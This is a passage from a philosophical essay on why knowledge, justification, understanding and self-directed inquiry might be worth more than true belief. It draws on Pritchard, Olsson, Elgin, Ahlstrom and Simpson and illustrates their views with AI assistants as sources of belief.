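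Suppose an assistant answers a user's question correctly. There is a 90% chance that a similar question comes up again, a 90% chance that she still has the assistant when it does, and a 90% chance that she then uses it. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, she has about a 69% chance of getting another true belief this way (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). If it is right only 60% of the time, and the first correct answer was partly luck, her chance is about 44%.

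Pritchard objects that this shows only that a reliable machine is worth more than an unreliable one, which nobody denies. The question was whether a good cup of coffee is worth more because a reliable machine made it. Olsson replies that we should compare whole situations, such as having a true belief because of a reliable source and having one by luck. He thinks knowledge has extra value because it is a sign of true beliefs to come, just as a good medical test result is welcome because it indicates health, although it doesn't cause it.

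This does show that the user of the reliable assistant is usually in a better position, but her advantage comes from her future use of it. If she never asks it anything again, today's answer is worth no more to her than the lucky one.

Goldman's preferred reply is that a type of thing can come to have value of its own by regularly producing something else that is valuable. We think a kind motive is good even when the action it leads to goes wrong, and he suggests that reliable methods acquire value in the same way. Pritchard compares this to a miser's love of money. The miser comes to value money for its own sake, but that doesn't give money value of its own. Pritchard thinks the comparison with motives works only because moral goods are good without qualification, and he sees no reason to say this of true belief in general.

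### Tying true beliefs down

Plato's *Meno* gives a much older answer to why knowledge is worth more than true opinion (quoted here in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Socrates grants that a guide with only a true opinion will get travellers to Larissa, but he compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which were said to wander off unless tied up. True opinions do us good while they stay, but they soon "run away out of the human soul" unless we secure them with "causal reasoning", which means working out why they are true. They then become knowledge and last. For example, if the road to Larissa starts off in what seems the wrong direction, someone with only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back.

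In *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, Olsson (2007) argues that a reliable source can make beliefs more stable even without such reasoning. In his example, a driver heading for Larissa has an unreliable navigation computer. It correctly directs her to turn right at the first junction, but later directs her down a dead-end road. She concludes that the computer is unreliable and begins to doubt its earlier, correct advice too. This would have been less likely with a reliable computer. Coffee is different because a bad second cup doesn't affect the good one you have already drunk.

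The argument depends on people noticing errors, being willing to give up beliefs, and remembering where each belief came from. The assumption about memory is the weakest. Olsson mentions experiments in which people rarely remembered their reasons for a belief and often kept it after the evidence for it had been discredited. He replies that the participants had no stake in those beliefs, and that others, such as scientists and politicians, keep better track because they may have to defend their views. He also allows the record to be on paper or in a computer file, so a saved conversation with an AI assistant would count, but it helps only if the user goes back to it.

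The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig objects that dogmatic beliefs can be at least as stable as knowledge. Olsson answers that true beliefs from reliable sources are still more likely to last than true beliefs from unreliable ones, just as birds are more likely to fly than things that aren't birds, even though aeroplanes fly. This is a fair reply, but Kvanvig's example also shows that stability is not always an advantage, because dogmatism preserves false beliefs just as well as true ones.

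It is also a problem for Pritchard's answer to Sosa. Pritchard called the brainwashed person's situation unstable, but thorough brainwashing might leave her beliefs unshakeable. She would then have many true beliefs and need nothing more to preserve them. If she still lacks something epistemically, that thing must be good apart from its tendency to produce or preserve true beliefs.

### Is justification good in itself?

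Greco divides veritism into two claims. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a good counts as epistemic because of its relation to truth. He rejects the second claim, that truth is the only epistemic good worth having for its own sake, because being a means to truth is only one way of being related to it. Knowledge has truth as a part, and justified belief aims at truth. Greco thinks these relations can make knowledge and justified belief epistemically good in their own right. If so, premise 2 of the swamping argument is false.

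He supports this with an example from Linda Zagzebski in which the sound of a human voice eases pain, but nobody knows this. Chatting near a patient would then do as much good as an act of compassion, yet we would think more highly of the compassionate act. Similarly, a love of truth might add value to the beliefs it leads to.

Greco also appeals to the victim of Descartes' demon, who is deceived about everything around her. Her beliefs are false and her methods unreliable, but the beliefs still don't seem epistemically worthless. Pritchard responds that veritists can explain this without adding a second basic good, because the victim's methods would be reliable in a normal world and she is doing her best to reach the truth. He says we care about justification because we care about truth.

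Pritchard's response explains why we would call the victim's beliefs justified, but it doesn't show that they do her any good. Suppose the demon has a second victim, who believes whatever comes into her head. Both women are wrong about everything. Greco can say that the careful victim is epistemically better off, whereas a veritist has to say that she is only a better inquirer, who would do better in another world. The veritist's description seems at least as natural, since we can admire an archer's skill while accepting that she scored nothing because the wind carried all her arrows wide.

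Zagzebski's example has a similar weakness. The patient's relief is the same whether the speaker is compassionate or just chatting, so the motive improves only the act and perhaps our opinion of the speaker. With belief, the inquirer is also the person who is supposed to benefit, so it is easy to confuse deserving more credit with being better off. The improvement condition is about being better off. The unshakeable encyclopaedia believer is probably the best evidence for Greco's view, since many people will feel that she lacks something. But she also does not understand what she believes and had no say in coming to believe it, so the missing good may not be justification.

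### Correct verdicts without grounds

The claim that justification is good in itself and the claim that it protects true beliefs have different implications for AI assistants. Suppose an assistant checks factual claims, replies only "true" or "false", and is right 98% of the time. A user asks it about a rumour that her city's main reservoir is nearly empty. It correctly replies "false", and she believes it.

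If justification matters because it protects a true belief, the value of giving her grounds depends on what happens later. They would add very little if she only wants to decide whether to forward a message. But if she discusses the reservoir for weeks, a neighbour may confidently contradict her, and she can reply only that the assistant disagreed. If it had shown her the water company's latest readings, she could cite them. The readings would also help if the assistant became less accurate after an update and she caught it in several mistakes. She might then doubt its earlier verdicts, including this one, but the readings would still support her belief.

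Other measures could also help users keep true beliefs. For instance, the developer could tell users when an update has changed the assistant's accuracy, so that they don't discard verdicts from before the change. In the 2% of cases where the verdict is mistaken, a convincing explanation would make the error harder to correct. Explanations protect true beliefs better than false ones only if users can often tell when an explanation is poor.

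If justification is good in itself, a user whose belief was unjustified becomes better off as soon as she has adequate grounds for it, even if nobody ever challenges the belief. A developer could use this to defend giving reasons to people who asked only for a verdict. But this defence works only if a belief based on a verdict alone is unjustified, which is far from obvious.

Much of what anyone believes comes from trusting other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Lackey's example of a visitor who arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the area and directs her correctly. Most people would say that the visitor now knows the way, although her only evidence is what she was told. If she doesn't, we know much less than we think we do. The example also counts against the idea that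 knowledge is always true belief reached through one's own competence. The visitor used some competence, since she would not have asked just anyone or believed every answer, but her belief is true mainly because of what the passer-by knew.

By the same reasoning, the user of the fact-checking assistant may well know that the rumour is false. For a reliabilist, her belief is justified simply because it came from a reliable source. On stricter theories she also needs some reason to think the source reliable, but this could be a reason to trust the assistant in general, without any evidence about the reservoir. Many users would therefore have justification already, so the claim that it is good in itself gives the developer less reason to add grounds than it seemed to.

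The basis for trust still matters, because a single correct answer is little evidence that its source is reliable. Olsson imagines a traveller who has to pass three junctions on the way to Larissa. A local man correctly tells him to go right at the first and offers to come along. If a friend then reveals that the advice was a lucky guess, the traveller should hesitate to accept the offer.

Three users of the fact-checking assistant could likewise hold the same true belief about the reservoir for different reasons. Ruth trusts the assistant because she has compared fifty of its verdicts with facts she had learnt elsewhere, Omar because he has read independent test results, and Dan because it sounds confident. A simple reliabilist might call all three beliefs justified, since they come from the same reliable assistant. But Dan's method could equally be described as believing whatever sounds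 confident, which is not reliable at all, and reliabilists have long disagreed about how to choose between such descriptions. If the assistant became less accurate but kept its confident tone, Ruth could find out by checking again and Omar by reading newer results. Dan would go on believing it, so he is not much better placed than the people who were lucky in their encyclopaedia.

A developer could therefore make users' beliefs considerably better justified by publishing error rates and making verdicts easy to check, without explaining any single verdict. The error rates would have to be fairly specific. If 50 of 1,000 test questions concern local matters, and the assistant gets 15 of those wrong but only 5 of the others, it is right 98% of the time overall and 70% of the time on local matters. A user who relies on the 98% figure when she asks about her city's reservoir has evidence that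 the assistant is reliable, but nearly all of it comes from questions on other subjects.

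## What does understanding add to true belief?

Ruth, who has compared fifty of the fact-checking assistant's verdicts with things she already knew, has good reason to believe that the rumour about her city's reservoir is false. She may still not understand why the reservoir has stayed full through a dry summer, and more evidence of the assistant's accuracy wouldn't help her with that.

Pritchard separates understanding from knowledge with the example of a child whose house has burned down. A parent, who is a reliable source, tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, so he knows the cause. But he can't see how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

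The child fails to understand one event. People also talk of understanding a whole subject, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, which means grasping how the many facts about it fit together. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that neither sort reduces to the other. In *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, Pritchard treats understanding why particular things are so as more basic, and thinks a person understands a subject once she has fitted enough of these pieces together. Elgin thinks understanding the subject comes first.

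An AI assistant could easily help someone understand individual parts of a subject but not how they fit together. An apprentice electrician might ask it about forty faults and come to understand why each one happened. She could still not understand how a house's wiring works as a system, and so fail to foresee that moving the oven to another circuit will overload that circuit.

### What the child is missing

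On Kvanvig's account, someone understands a subject if her beliefs about it are true and she grasps how they relate to one another. She sees which facts explain others, which follow from others, and which make others more likely.

Kvanvig is more permissive than most about where this grasp comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes his example of someone who reads an error-filled history of the Comanche, but whose dyslexia miraculously turns every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks she could come to understand the subject this way. Pritchard thinks this involves too much luck, and that the grasp has to come from a reliable source. But he thinks someone could gain understanding by happening to pick the one good source among many bad ones, even though that luck would keep her from having knowledge. If either of them is right, understanding is not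 simply knowledge with something added, because a person can understand without knowing.

The philosopher Alison Hills replaces the metaphor of "grasping" with a set of abilities she calls "cognitive control". She holds that understanding why something is so requires these abilities, which include following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, drawing the conclusion from the reason, supplying the reason for the conclusion, and doing the same in similar cases. A person with enough of this control can also say what would have happened if things had been different.

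We can test for these abilities. Suppose the fire began at a loose joint in a wire. The joint resists the current and gives off heat at a rate equal to the square of the current times the resistance. At 10 amps and 0.5 ohms, that is 50 watts, about the power of a soldering iron, inside a wall and next to dry wood.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Following an explanation | Read an account of the fire with one step removed, and say what is missing |
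| Explaining in one's own words | Tell a friend how the wiring started the fire, without reusing the assistant's phrases |
| Reasoning from cause to effect | Given a loose joint next to dry wood, say what is likely to happen |
| Reasoning from effect to cause | Given photographs of the burnt wall, choose the likeliest of four causes |
| Handling similar cases | Explain why a tightly coiled extension lead can melt when it powers a heater |
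| Answering what-if questions | Say what would have happened with half the current (a quarter of the heat) or with a wire of another colour (no difference) |

The child would fail nearly all of these, but he would get full marks on a quiz that asked only what caused the fire. The test questions also have to be new to the person taking them, since anyone can memorise the answers to a fixed list. Asking people whether they understand would be no use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who says people often think they understand how a helicopter gains lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong.

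A veritist may suspect that having these abilities is just a matter of having more true beliefs. The child has one true belief about the wiring, while a fire investigator has hundreds. If someone taught the child about current, resistance and the temperature at which wood catches fire, he would presumably understand the fire too. Stephen Grimm and Ahlstrom-Vij have challenged this view with the case of a trainee fire investigator. Her instructor answers every question she can think of, and she believes every answer, but she still can't make sense of a complicated fire scene on her own. If she and her instructor have the same beliefs and only the instructor understands, true beliefs are not enough for understanding.

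The veritist can reply that they don't have the same beliefs. A small child who says her father is a doctor has only a dim idea of what a doctor is, so we would hesitate to credit her with the belief an adult would express in the same words. The trainee may likewise only half believe some of what she repeats. This reply may well save veritism, but it makes true beliefs much harder to count. If repeating an answer no longer shows that a user has gained the belief, we would have to find out by asking her to explain and apply it, which is also how we would test for understanding.

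### Is understanding worth more than the true beliefs it contains?

Kvanvig thinks understanding is worth more than true belief alone, and that the extra value comes from grasping how our beliefs are connected. We can't always check directly whether a belief is true, so we have to aim at something we can check, such as how well our beliefs fit together. Kvanvig calls this an intentional means to the truth, meaning one that a person adopts in trying to reach it. He holds that such means have value even when they don't make us more likely to reach the truth.

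Ahlstrom considers two ways to read Kvanvig's claim. Kvanvig may mean that any sincere attempt to reach the truth has epistemic value. But then someone who sincerely seeks the truth by a method that leads her steadily away from it would gain epistemic value by using that method, which Ahlstrom finds highly implausible. Or Kvanvig may mean that there is something good about grasping connections in particular as a means to the truth. Ahlstrom finds three benefits of this grasp in Kvanvig's book. It leads to new truths, organises our thinking in a way that helps us act, and gives us a satisfying sense that an inquiry is complete. A veritist already counts the new truths as epistemic goods. The organisation is useful in practice and the satisfaction is pleasant, but Ahlstrom sees no reason to call either an epistemic good.

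In his 2013 paper on epistemic paternalism, Pritchard takes a different route and argues that understanding has ethical value. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A strong achievement is a success that comes from a person's own ability and either takes significant skill or overcomes a significant obstacle.
2. Strong achievements are part of a good life.
3. Understanding always involves a strong achievement of an intellectual kind.
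4. Therefore, understanding has ethical value, as part of a good life.

To support step 2, Pritchard asks us to imagine a life full of successes that all came from luck. He expects us to find it poorer than a life in which the person earned them. He limits the claim to strong achievements because raising your arm is also a success through ability, and nobody thinks it makes a life better. Raising your arm while recovering from an operation on it does count as a strong achievement, because you overcome an obstacle. A great tennis player's brilliant shot also counts, even if it comes easily to him, because of the skill involved.

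For step 3, Pritchard returns to the burned house. The child learned the cause passively, but to understand it he would have to grasp how wiring can start a fire. Sherlock Holmes might understand at a glance why a house is burning, but only because he is so skilled. Knowledge often requires no effort and little skill, since we learn a great deal about our surroundings just by looking. Pritchard therefore rejects a parallel argument for the ethical value of knowledge. Knowledge may be an achievement if every success through ability counts as one, but many achievements of that kind are worthless. Strong achievements may all be valuable, but much of our knowledge doesn't qualify as a strong achievement.

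Step 3 is the weakest part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Carter and Emma Gordon, who point out that someone can understand why her tumble-dryer isn't working (it is unplugged) without overcoming any real obstacle or using any notable skill. Pritchard could reply that this does take skill, which adults overlook because they acquired it so long ago. But recognising a tumble-dryer takes the same sort of skill, so the reply would make much ordinary knowledge a strong achievement too and undermine the contrast he wants between knowledge and understanding. Carter and Gordon conclude that only understanding of broad subjects has the special value. If they are right, the argument doesn't cover much of what people ask AI assistants to explain.

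Ahlstrom criticised an earlier version of the argument in 2010. On his reconstruction, Pritchard held that intellectual achievements are good for their own sake, without qualification, and that anything good in this way must also be *epistemically* good for its own sake. Ahlstrom replied that this doesn't follow, since pleasure may be good for its own sake without being an epistemic good. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the 2013 version, in which Pritchard claims only ethical value for understanding and lets veritists say that truth is the one basic epistemic good. Ahlstrom's objections to Kvanvig don't apply to it either, because Pritchard doesn't appeal to the value of trying or to a sense of completeness.

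Another of Ahlstrom's objections does carry over to the 2013 version. Pritchard had asked readers whether they would rather succeed through ability or merely succeed, if the practical advantages and disadvantages were the same. Ahlstrom answered that people might prefer achievement only because they enjoy it. The 2013 version also relies on our reactions to an imagined life, so it faces the same doubt. We can partly remove the doubt by imagining two people who are equally pleased with themselves, one who solved her problems through ability and one who was merely lucky and never finds out. Many people would still rather be the first, so enjoyment can't be the whole explanation. But this also appeals to intuition, and Ahlstrom thinks intuitions on such fine points need independent support.

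Even if the 2013 argument succeeds, a veritist can accept its conclusion. She can say that understanding the fire makes a child's life better, but that he is epistemically better off only because of the true beliefs he gained along the way.

### Useful falsehoods

Kvanvig and Pritchard assume that understanding requires mostly true beliefs. Martín‑Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific Understanding*, calls this the most accepted approach in the philosophy of science. Elgin rejects it in *True Enough* (2017) because scientists rely on "felicitous falsehoods", her term for claims that aren't strictly true but help us understand.

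Elgin's favourite example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It holds exactly only for a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, and no such gas exists. But it accounts well for how ordinary gases behave at everyday pressures. Elgin argues that idealisations like this are part of the understanding science gives us. Such understanding must be "grounded in fact" but doesn't have to be true in every part, so she concludes that truth can't be the standard for good inquiry.

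Suppose someone asks an assistant why her car's tyre-pressure light comes on during cold mornings. It tells her that air consists of tiny points that fly about without affecting one another, and that they hit the inside of the tyre less hard when it's cold. She can now work out for herself how much the pressure drops. If the gauge reads 2.2 bar at 20°C, the total pressure, including that of the atmosphere, is about 3.2 bar. The total pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature, so when the air cools from 293 kelvin to freezing point, 273 kelvin, it falls to about 3.0 bar and the gauge reads 2.0. She now understands the warning light much better, but if she took the description literally, she also has a false belief about air.

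Pritchard has two replies to Elgin. The first is that scientists who use the ideal gas law know it is an idealisation. They believe it's a useful tool for understanding real gases, which is true, so they have no false belief that would be a problem for veritism. The second is that understanding comes in degrees. Someone can understand quantum physics while holding some false beliefs about it, as long as these are peripheral and the central ones are true. Correcting the false beliefs would improve her understanding.

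The reply about scientists is convincing, but it doesn't help the driver, who had no way of knowing that the assistant had simplified. The assistant could have briefly told her that real molecules do have a size, but that their size makes hardly any difference in a tyre. She would then have had the understanding without the false belief. Many apparent conflicts between truth and understanding could probably be resolved as easily, although a beginner can take in only so many qualifications before she gets confused. If the driver misses the qualification, Pritchard can still say that her error is peripheral.

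Pritchard has more difficulty with the students in Bullock's example, whose teacher presents Newtonian mechanics as a complete account of motion. Their false belief is about as central as a belief can be, so he would apparently have to say that they don't yet understand motion. Yet they would do very well on tests like those for the fire if the questions were about cricket balls and bridges, and would start to fail when asked about electrons. How much a person can get wrong and still understand something therefore seems to depend on the range of questions we expect them to handle. Neither Pritchard's distinction between central and peripheral beliefs nor Elgin's demand for grounding in fact determines what that range should be.

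### Does caring about the truth lead to understanding?

Suppose you ask an expert a question and she gives you the correct answer. You know it's correct, but it makes no sense to you. Pritchard, who gives this example in *Understanding and veritism* (2024), accepts that you should keep inquiring until you understand. This looks like a problem for veritists, because you already have the truth.

*Understanding and veritism* denies that veritism conflicts with the view that inquiry should aim at understanding. Its main claim is that anyone who properly cares about the truth will already want to understand. In *Veritic Desire*, Pritchard (2021) describes the love of truth as a desire to understand the fundamental nature of reality. He regards this desire as a refined form of a cruder drive for truth, not a mixture of that drive with some other goal.

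The claim depends on his view that loving the truth doesn't mean wanting as many true beliefs as possible, a view he also uses to answer the trivial-truths objection. A veritist who counts true beliefs needs another reason for you to keep going after the expert answers. She can say that understanding would bring you further truths, such as answers to related questions. But if those truths didn't interest you, or if you could get them more quickly by asking the expert again, she would have no reason to recommend understanding.

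The two kinds of veritist may therefore disagree about what to do for someone else. In his 2013 paper, Pritchard imagines hiding some feature of a person's surroundings because noticing it would make her doubt things that are true. Noticing it might also be a crucial step towards understanding her situation. An assistant's developers could face this choice with a user who rightly believes that a drug shortens an illness. Most trials support her belief, but one large trial found no benefit because the patients took the drug too late. Leaving that trial out protects her true belief, while describing it may make her doubt the drug but may also help her see that it works by stopping the infection early.

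Pritchard wrote in 2013 that a veritist would presumably choose to protect the true belief. He added in a footnote that veritists don't have to aim for the largest number of true beliefs, and his later work develops a version of veritism that doesn't. Someone who loved the truth in his sense would want to hear about the trial. A veritist who does aim for the largest number would want her to hear about it only if the expected gain in true beliefs outweighed the risk of losing the one she had.

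Pritchard has thus shown that veritists *can* value understanding, but much of the old dispute continues among veritists. His account also raises a problem. Suppose two people have the same true beliefs about a subject and only one of them understands it. If he says that the one who understands is in closer contact with reality, this contact must consist of more than true belief. It is then hard to see what he is denying when he denies that understanding is a basic epistemic good.

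Pritchard and Elgin disagree about why understanding is good, but both would want to know whether an assistant's users understand more, so their disagreement matters less for evaluating the assistant than it might seem. The abilities Hills describes could also give Pritchard's theory a rough way to measure contact with reality, which it lacks. Someone who can say what would happen if the current were halved grasps the facts about wiring better than someone who can only repeat them.

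### Can an assistant's explanation pass understanding on?

Telling someone that the next train leaves at 4:15 is usually enough for them to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for doubting that understanding can be passed on this way. Linda Zagzebski argues that each person has to see the connections first hand. Hills compares understanding to a skill. A cyclist can't pass on her ability to ride by describing it, and similarly, a teacher may explain diabetes well to students who still don't see how the disease works.

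Zagzebski's reason is weaker than it seems, because nobody else can do my believing for me either, yet people pass on beliefs by telling all the time. Telling also sometimes seems to be enough for understanding. If you arrive late and I ask why, you can say "traffic", and I understand at once. Defenders of this view say that telling works when the listener already has the right concepts and background knowledge, which they call scaffolding.

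The traffic example works because I already know how a traffic jam delays people, so the one word tells me the only thing I was missing. "Faulty wiring" does the same for an electrician. The child lacks almost all the other knowledge he would need, so to him it is just a phrase. Both listeners have to connect what they hear with what they already know, but the electrician does this so quickly that the understanding seems to come with the words. An explanation always gives the listener something to work with, but whether it also gives him understanding depends on how much he still has to work out and whether he can do it.

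An assistant has an advantage over a textbook here because it can find out what the child is missing. It could ask whether he has ever felt a phone charger get warm, and build on his answer. It doesn't need any understanding of its own to help him, just as a map doesn't need any to help people grasp how Manhattan's streets connect. But nobody can tell from the text of an explanation whether it produced understanding. The same paragraph about current and resistance could give understanding to an adult who remembers some school physics but leave the child able only to repeat it.

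Good explanations also pose a problem for the achievement argument. A clear explanation removes obstacles and reduces the skill the listener needs, so the better an assistant explains something, the less of an achievement it is to understand it. If understanding were especially valuable because it is a strong achievement, a better explanation could make the understanding worth less. Pritchard does say that parents often do better to give a child the information she needs to find an answer than to give her the answer. But suppose two apprentice electricians can pass exactly the same tests, one after puzzling over circuits for a month and the other after an excellent explanation that took an afternoon. They understand wiring equally well, so if the first apprentice has gained something more, it must come from having done more of the work herself.

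## Is it good in itself to direct one's own inquiry?

An apprentice electrician who learns wiring from an afternoon's explanation does less of the work than one who puzzles over circuits for a month. But the first apprentice may direct her inquiry just as much, if she decides for herself that an explanation is the quickest way to learn and knows what to ask. Epistemic agency is a matter of directing one's own inquiry, so whether it is good in itself depends partly on what an inquirer can direct.

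### What an inquirer controls

On the simplest account, epistemic agency is control over what one believes. Ahlstrom rejects this because nobody can believe things at will. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Alston, who asks whether you could start believing, for $500 million, that the Roman Empire still controls Western Europe. Alston also argues that looking for evidence would show indirect control over belief, like the control we have over a room's temperature by turning a dial, only if we looked in order to reach one particular belief. An honest inquirer doesn't search that way, so she controls her search but not what it leads her to believe.

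Other philosophers locate epistemic agency in reflection on one's reasons. Richard Moran accepts that we can't pick our beliefs, but thinks we have authority over them when we deliberate, because we then let them depend on our reasons. Ahlstrom doesn't deny this, but objects that such authority is no use to anyone giving advice, since a person who follows the reasons as they strike her can't simply be talked into concluding something else. Ernest Sosa holds that reflection generally makes us more likely to be right. The psychological evidence is less encouraging, because people who examine the grounds for their beliefs tend to find them good even when they aren't.

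Hilary Kornblith, who supervised the dissertation, went further and called the appeal to epistemic agency "nothing more than a bit of mythology". Ahlstrom reports that Kornblith imagines serving on a jury. He can choose to attend to a piece of evidence, just as he can choose to turn his head. But once he has turned his head and opened his eyes, he doesn't choose what he comes to believe, and he thinks the same is true once he attends to the evidence. Animals do the same whenever they look at something.

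Ahlstrom replies that Kornblith assumes epistemic agency requires control over belief. A medical student can't choose what she sees on an x-ray plate, but she can choose where to look, and her teacher can improve her diagnoses by telling her where to look. Epistemic agency therefore consists in the actions of inquiry, such as gathering information, choosing a method and deciding when to reflect. These actions have to aim at true belief but don't have to achieve it. An astrologer who sincerely studies the planets to predict how people will behave is an epistemic agent, though a very bad one. Drawing a conclusion counts as such an action only in a limited sense, since a person can decide when she has enough evidence but not what it will convince her of.

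This answers Kornblith but sets a low standard. Elgin sets a higher one in a 2013 article on epistemic agency, where she adapts Kant's idea that moral agents make the laws that bind them. She argues that epistemic agents help make the rules and standards of inquiry they follow, and share responsibility for what they and their peers believe. A student who applies a statistical test correctly, but only because she is following her textbook, is carrying out an inquiry in Ahlstrom's sense. To be an agent in Elgin's sense, she would also have to see herself as answerable for whether the test is a good one to use.

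### Choosing to defer

Neither account requires people to work alone. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, criticises a well-known definition on which an epistemically autonomous person "takes no one else's word for anything". Nobody lives like this, and few would want to. He instead gives the example of an aspiring chess grandmaster. Her coach knows far more than she does about openings and endgames, so she would be foolish to ignore him. But on some days she is the better judge of what she is ready to take in, so she listens to his advice and decides for herself.

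How much of her own thinking should a person keep when she defers? Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that we should replace our own reasons with the verdict of an AI system if we recognise it as more reliable than we are. The argument for this is the system's track record, because mixing in our own weaker judgement will tend to make us less accurate. Lange prefers to treat the verdict as one very weighty reason among others. A user should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back or think again in four situations:

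- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Ruth, who tested the fact-checking assistant before trusting it, could defer to it in this way and still direct her inquiry. Dan, who trusts it because it sounds confident, would probably miss all four warnings. They might accept the same verdicts, so how much someone defers is a poor guide to how much agency she has. A person stops directing her inquiry when someone else decides that she must defer, and Ahlstrom thinks we should sometimes make that decision for people.

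### The case for taking choices away

Ahlstrom's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's judgements are biased, and each person underestimates how far this applies to them.
2. In some fields, simple statistical models are more accurate than unaided judgement.
3. People who are free to ignore these models often do so, because they are overconfident.
4. Therefore, where accuracy matters to us, we have a reason to remove the option of ignoring them.

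For the third step, he cites a 1996 study by Whitecotton in which professional financial analysts forecast companies' earnings. The more confident the analysts were, the more they departed from a model known to be highly reliable. Arkes and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 1986. A 2005 experiment by Sieck and Arkes suggests that confidence causes such departures rather than merely accompanying them. People given rigorous feedback on their own accuracy became less overconfident. They then relied on the model more than a control group did, and their judgements improved. Other studies found that neither rewarding accuracy nor urging people to try harder to be fair cured overconfidence. Ahlstrom thinks the feedback is too laborious to give to everyone, so he proposes making the models compulsory.

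The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best reason for ignoring a model. His example was a model that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week. If you learn that the man has just broken his leg, you should disregard the model. But people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they really have.

Overruling a more accurate model can add many errors. Suppose a model reads 100 scans and gets 95 right, while a doctor working alone gets 80 right. They disagree about 21 scans, and the model is right about 18 of them. If the doctor overrules the model on four scans and is right about three, the score rises to 97. If she overrules it on ten and is right about two, the score falls to 89. Overruling raises the score only if she is right more than half the times she does it, but she is right in only one in seven of their disagreements.

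With the Ottawa Ankle Rule, which Stiell and colleagues published in 1992, a doctor answers at most three questions to decide whether an injured ankle needs an x-ray. The rule misses very few fractures and can cut the number of ankle x-rays by up to 36%. Graham and colleagues reported in 2001 that 96% of emergency physicians in the United States knew the rule, but that 67% never used it or used it only sometimes.

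These figures are weaker evidence for Ahlstrom's argument than they look. A doctor who ignores the rule and x-rays every ankle will find nearly all the fractures, so she wastes time and money without necessarily forming more false beliefs. She may also ignore the rule because she is worried about being sued, rather than because she is overconfident. And if a compulsory rule did improve diagnoses, the main beneficiaries would be patients rather than the doctors bound by it, which is the same difficulty as in Goldman's jury case.

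Ahlstrom makes a similar argument about groups. In a discussion, information tends to influence the outcome in proportion to how many people had it beforehand, so a few well-informed members may make little difference. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give more weight to informed traders because those traders trade more. In a 1992 election market, the traders most active in setting prices made errors in 8% of their trades, compared with 47% for those who mostly accepted other people's prices. He concludes that officials should have to use market forecasts, where these exist, instead of the results of group discussion.

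Any such requirement will harm some people, such as a doctor who can tell when a leg is broken. In 2010 Ahlstrom thought it was enough for the population as a whole to be better off. Ahlstrom's 2013 book, as Simpson reports it, is stricter and allows an interference only if everyone affected is likely to benefit. It is much harder to show that every doctor in a hospital is likely to benefit than to show that the average doctor is.

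The argument still seriously weakens the idea that more freedom to inquire always leaves people better off. If the doctor would overrule the 95-point model ten times, she will have more true beliefs when she is not allowed to overrule it.

### Inquiry as practice and as a check

One reply is that people who stop inquiring lose the ability to do it. They also lose a way of noticing that a source has gone wrong. Lange argues that this matters more with AI systems than with human experts, because the systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt, and a good record encourages users to assume that the systems have already considered everything relevant.

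The doctor's own readings could be useful here even though the model is more accurate than she is. If the hospital buys a new scanner that makes the model less accurate, her readings may differ from the model's on 35 scans in 100 instead of 21. She won't know which reading is right for any one scan, but the sudden increase is a reason to investigate. She would have no differences to count if she had been copying the model's readings.

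*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, written by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, also warns about curiosity, since an assistant that solves problems before its user has put them into words may weaken her habit of noticing what she doesn't know. Finding out how often these losses occur requires experiments on how people perform without assistance.

Ahlstrom could accept all of this without giving up his view. The lost skills and unnoticed errors matter because they lead to fewer true beliefs later, so a sensible veritist would take them into account. The hospital could also guard against a failing model by having two or three specialists read a sample of scans without seeing the model's results. This reply shows only that some people have to keep inquiring.

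### Why unrequested help often misses

Simpson accepts paternalism in legal trials, where the question is settled in advance, but doubts that it works well where people choose what to learn. He imagines that you overhear a woman in a library say she wants to read about the Vietnam War. You know that one of the books on the shelf is unreliable, so you try to help by hiding it in your bag until she has gone. But people's questions change as they inquire, and she might have become interested in war photography, or in the battles her father fought in. The hidden book, despite its faults, might have been a good introduction to that, which you could have found out by asking her.

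People also differ in how they learn best at a given moment. Drawing on work by the philosopher Jane Friedman, Simpson points out that seeking new information takes time and attention that could go to remembering and thinking through what one already knows. No general rule determines the right balance. Someone with a strong interest in a new topic will probably gain most by pursuing it, while someone else may gain more by returning to an old one, and each usually knows better than an outsider which would help her more. Even a true and relevant fact can therefore distract someone if it arrives at the wrong time.

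Simpson thinks good teachers already work this way, so schools are a poor example to use in defending control over information. Ahlstrom-Vij had suggested that pupils might draw fewer false conclusions from a simple message, such as that all drugs are bad, than from an accurate account full of qualifications. Simpson suspects that such lessons have left many people with false beliefs about the relative dangers of marijuana, alcohol and prescription painkillers. But he offers no data, and he admits that which style of teaching works better is an empirical question. He supports his guess by noting that stories about education, from *Hard Times* to *Mona Lisa Smile*, nearly always present the rigid teacher as the bad one.

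Simpson and Ahlstrom disagree less than they seem to. An emergency doctor examining a patient's swollen ankle has one question to answer, and her curiosity about other things hardly matters, while the reader in the library is still working out what to ask. Compulsory methods suit the doctor much better than the reader, and most people who talk to an AI assistant are in both situations at different times.

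The argument from student-led learning also values agency as a means to learning. Simpson says explicitly that we should respect people's autonomy because they learn more when we do. The argument would be much weaker if someone could discover a person's interests without consulting her, and he concedes that this is sometimes possible. An assistant with access to a year of her conversations might do this quite well. But assistants also make consultation much easier. Simpson worries that nobody can ask each person online what they want to know, whereas an assistant already talks to its users one at a time.

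### Can interference make someone more autonomous?

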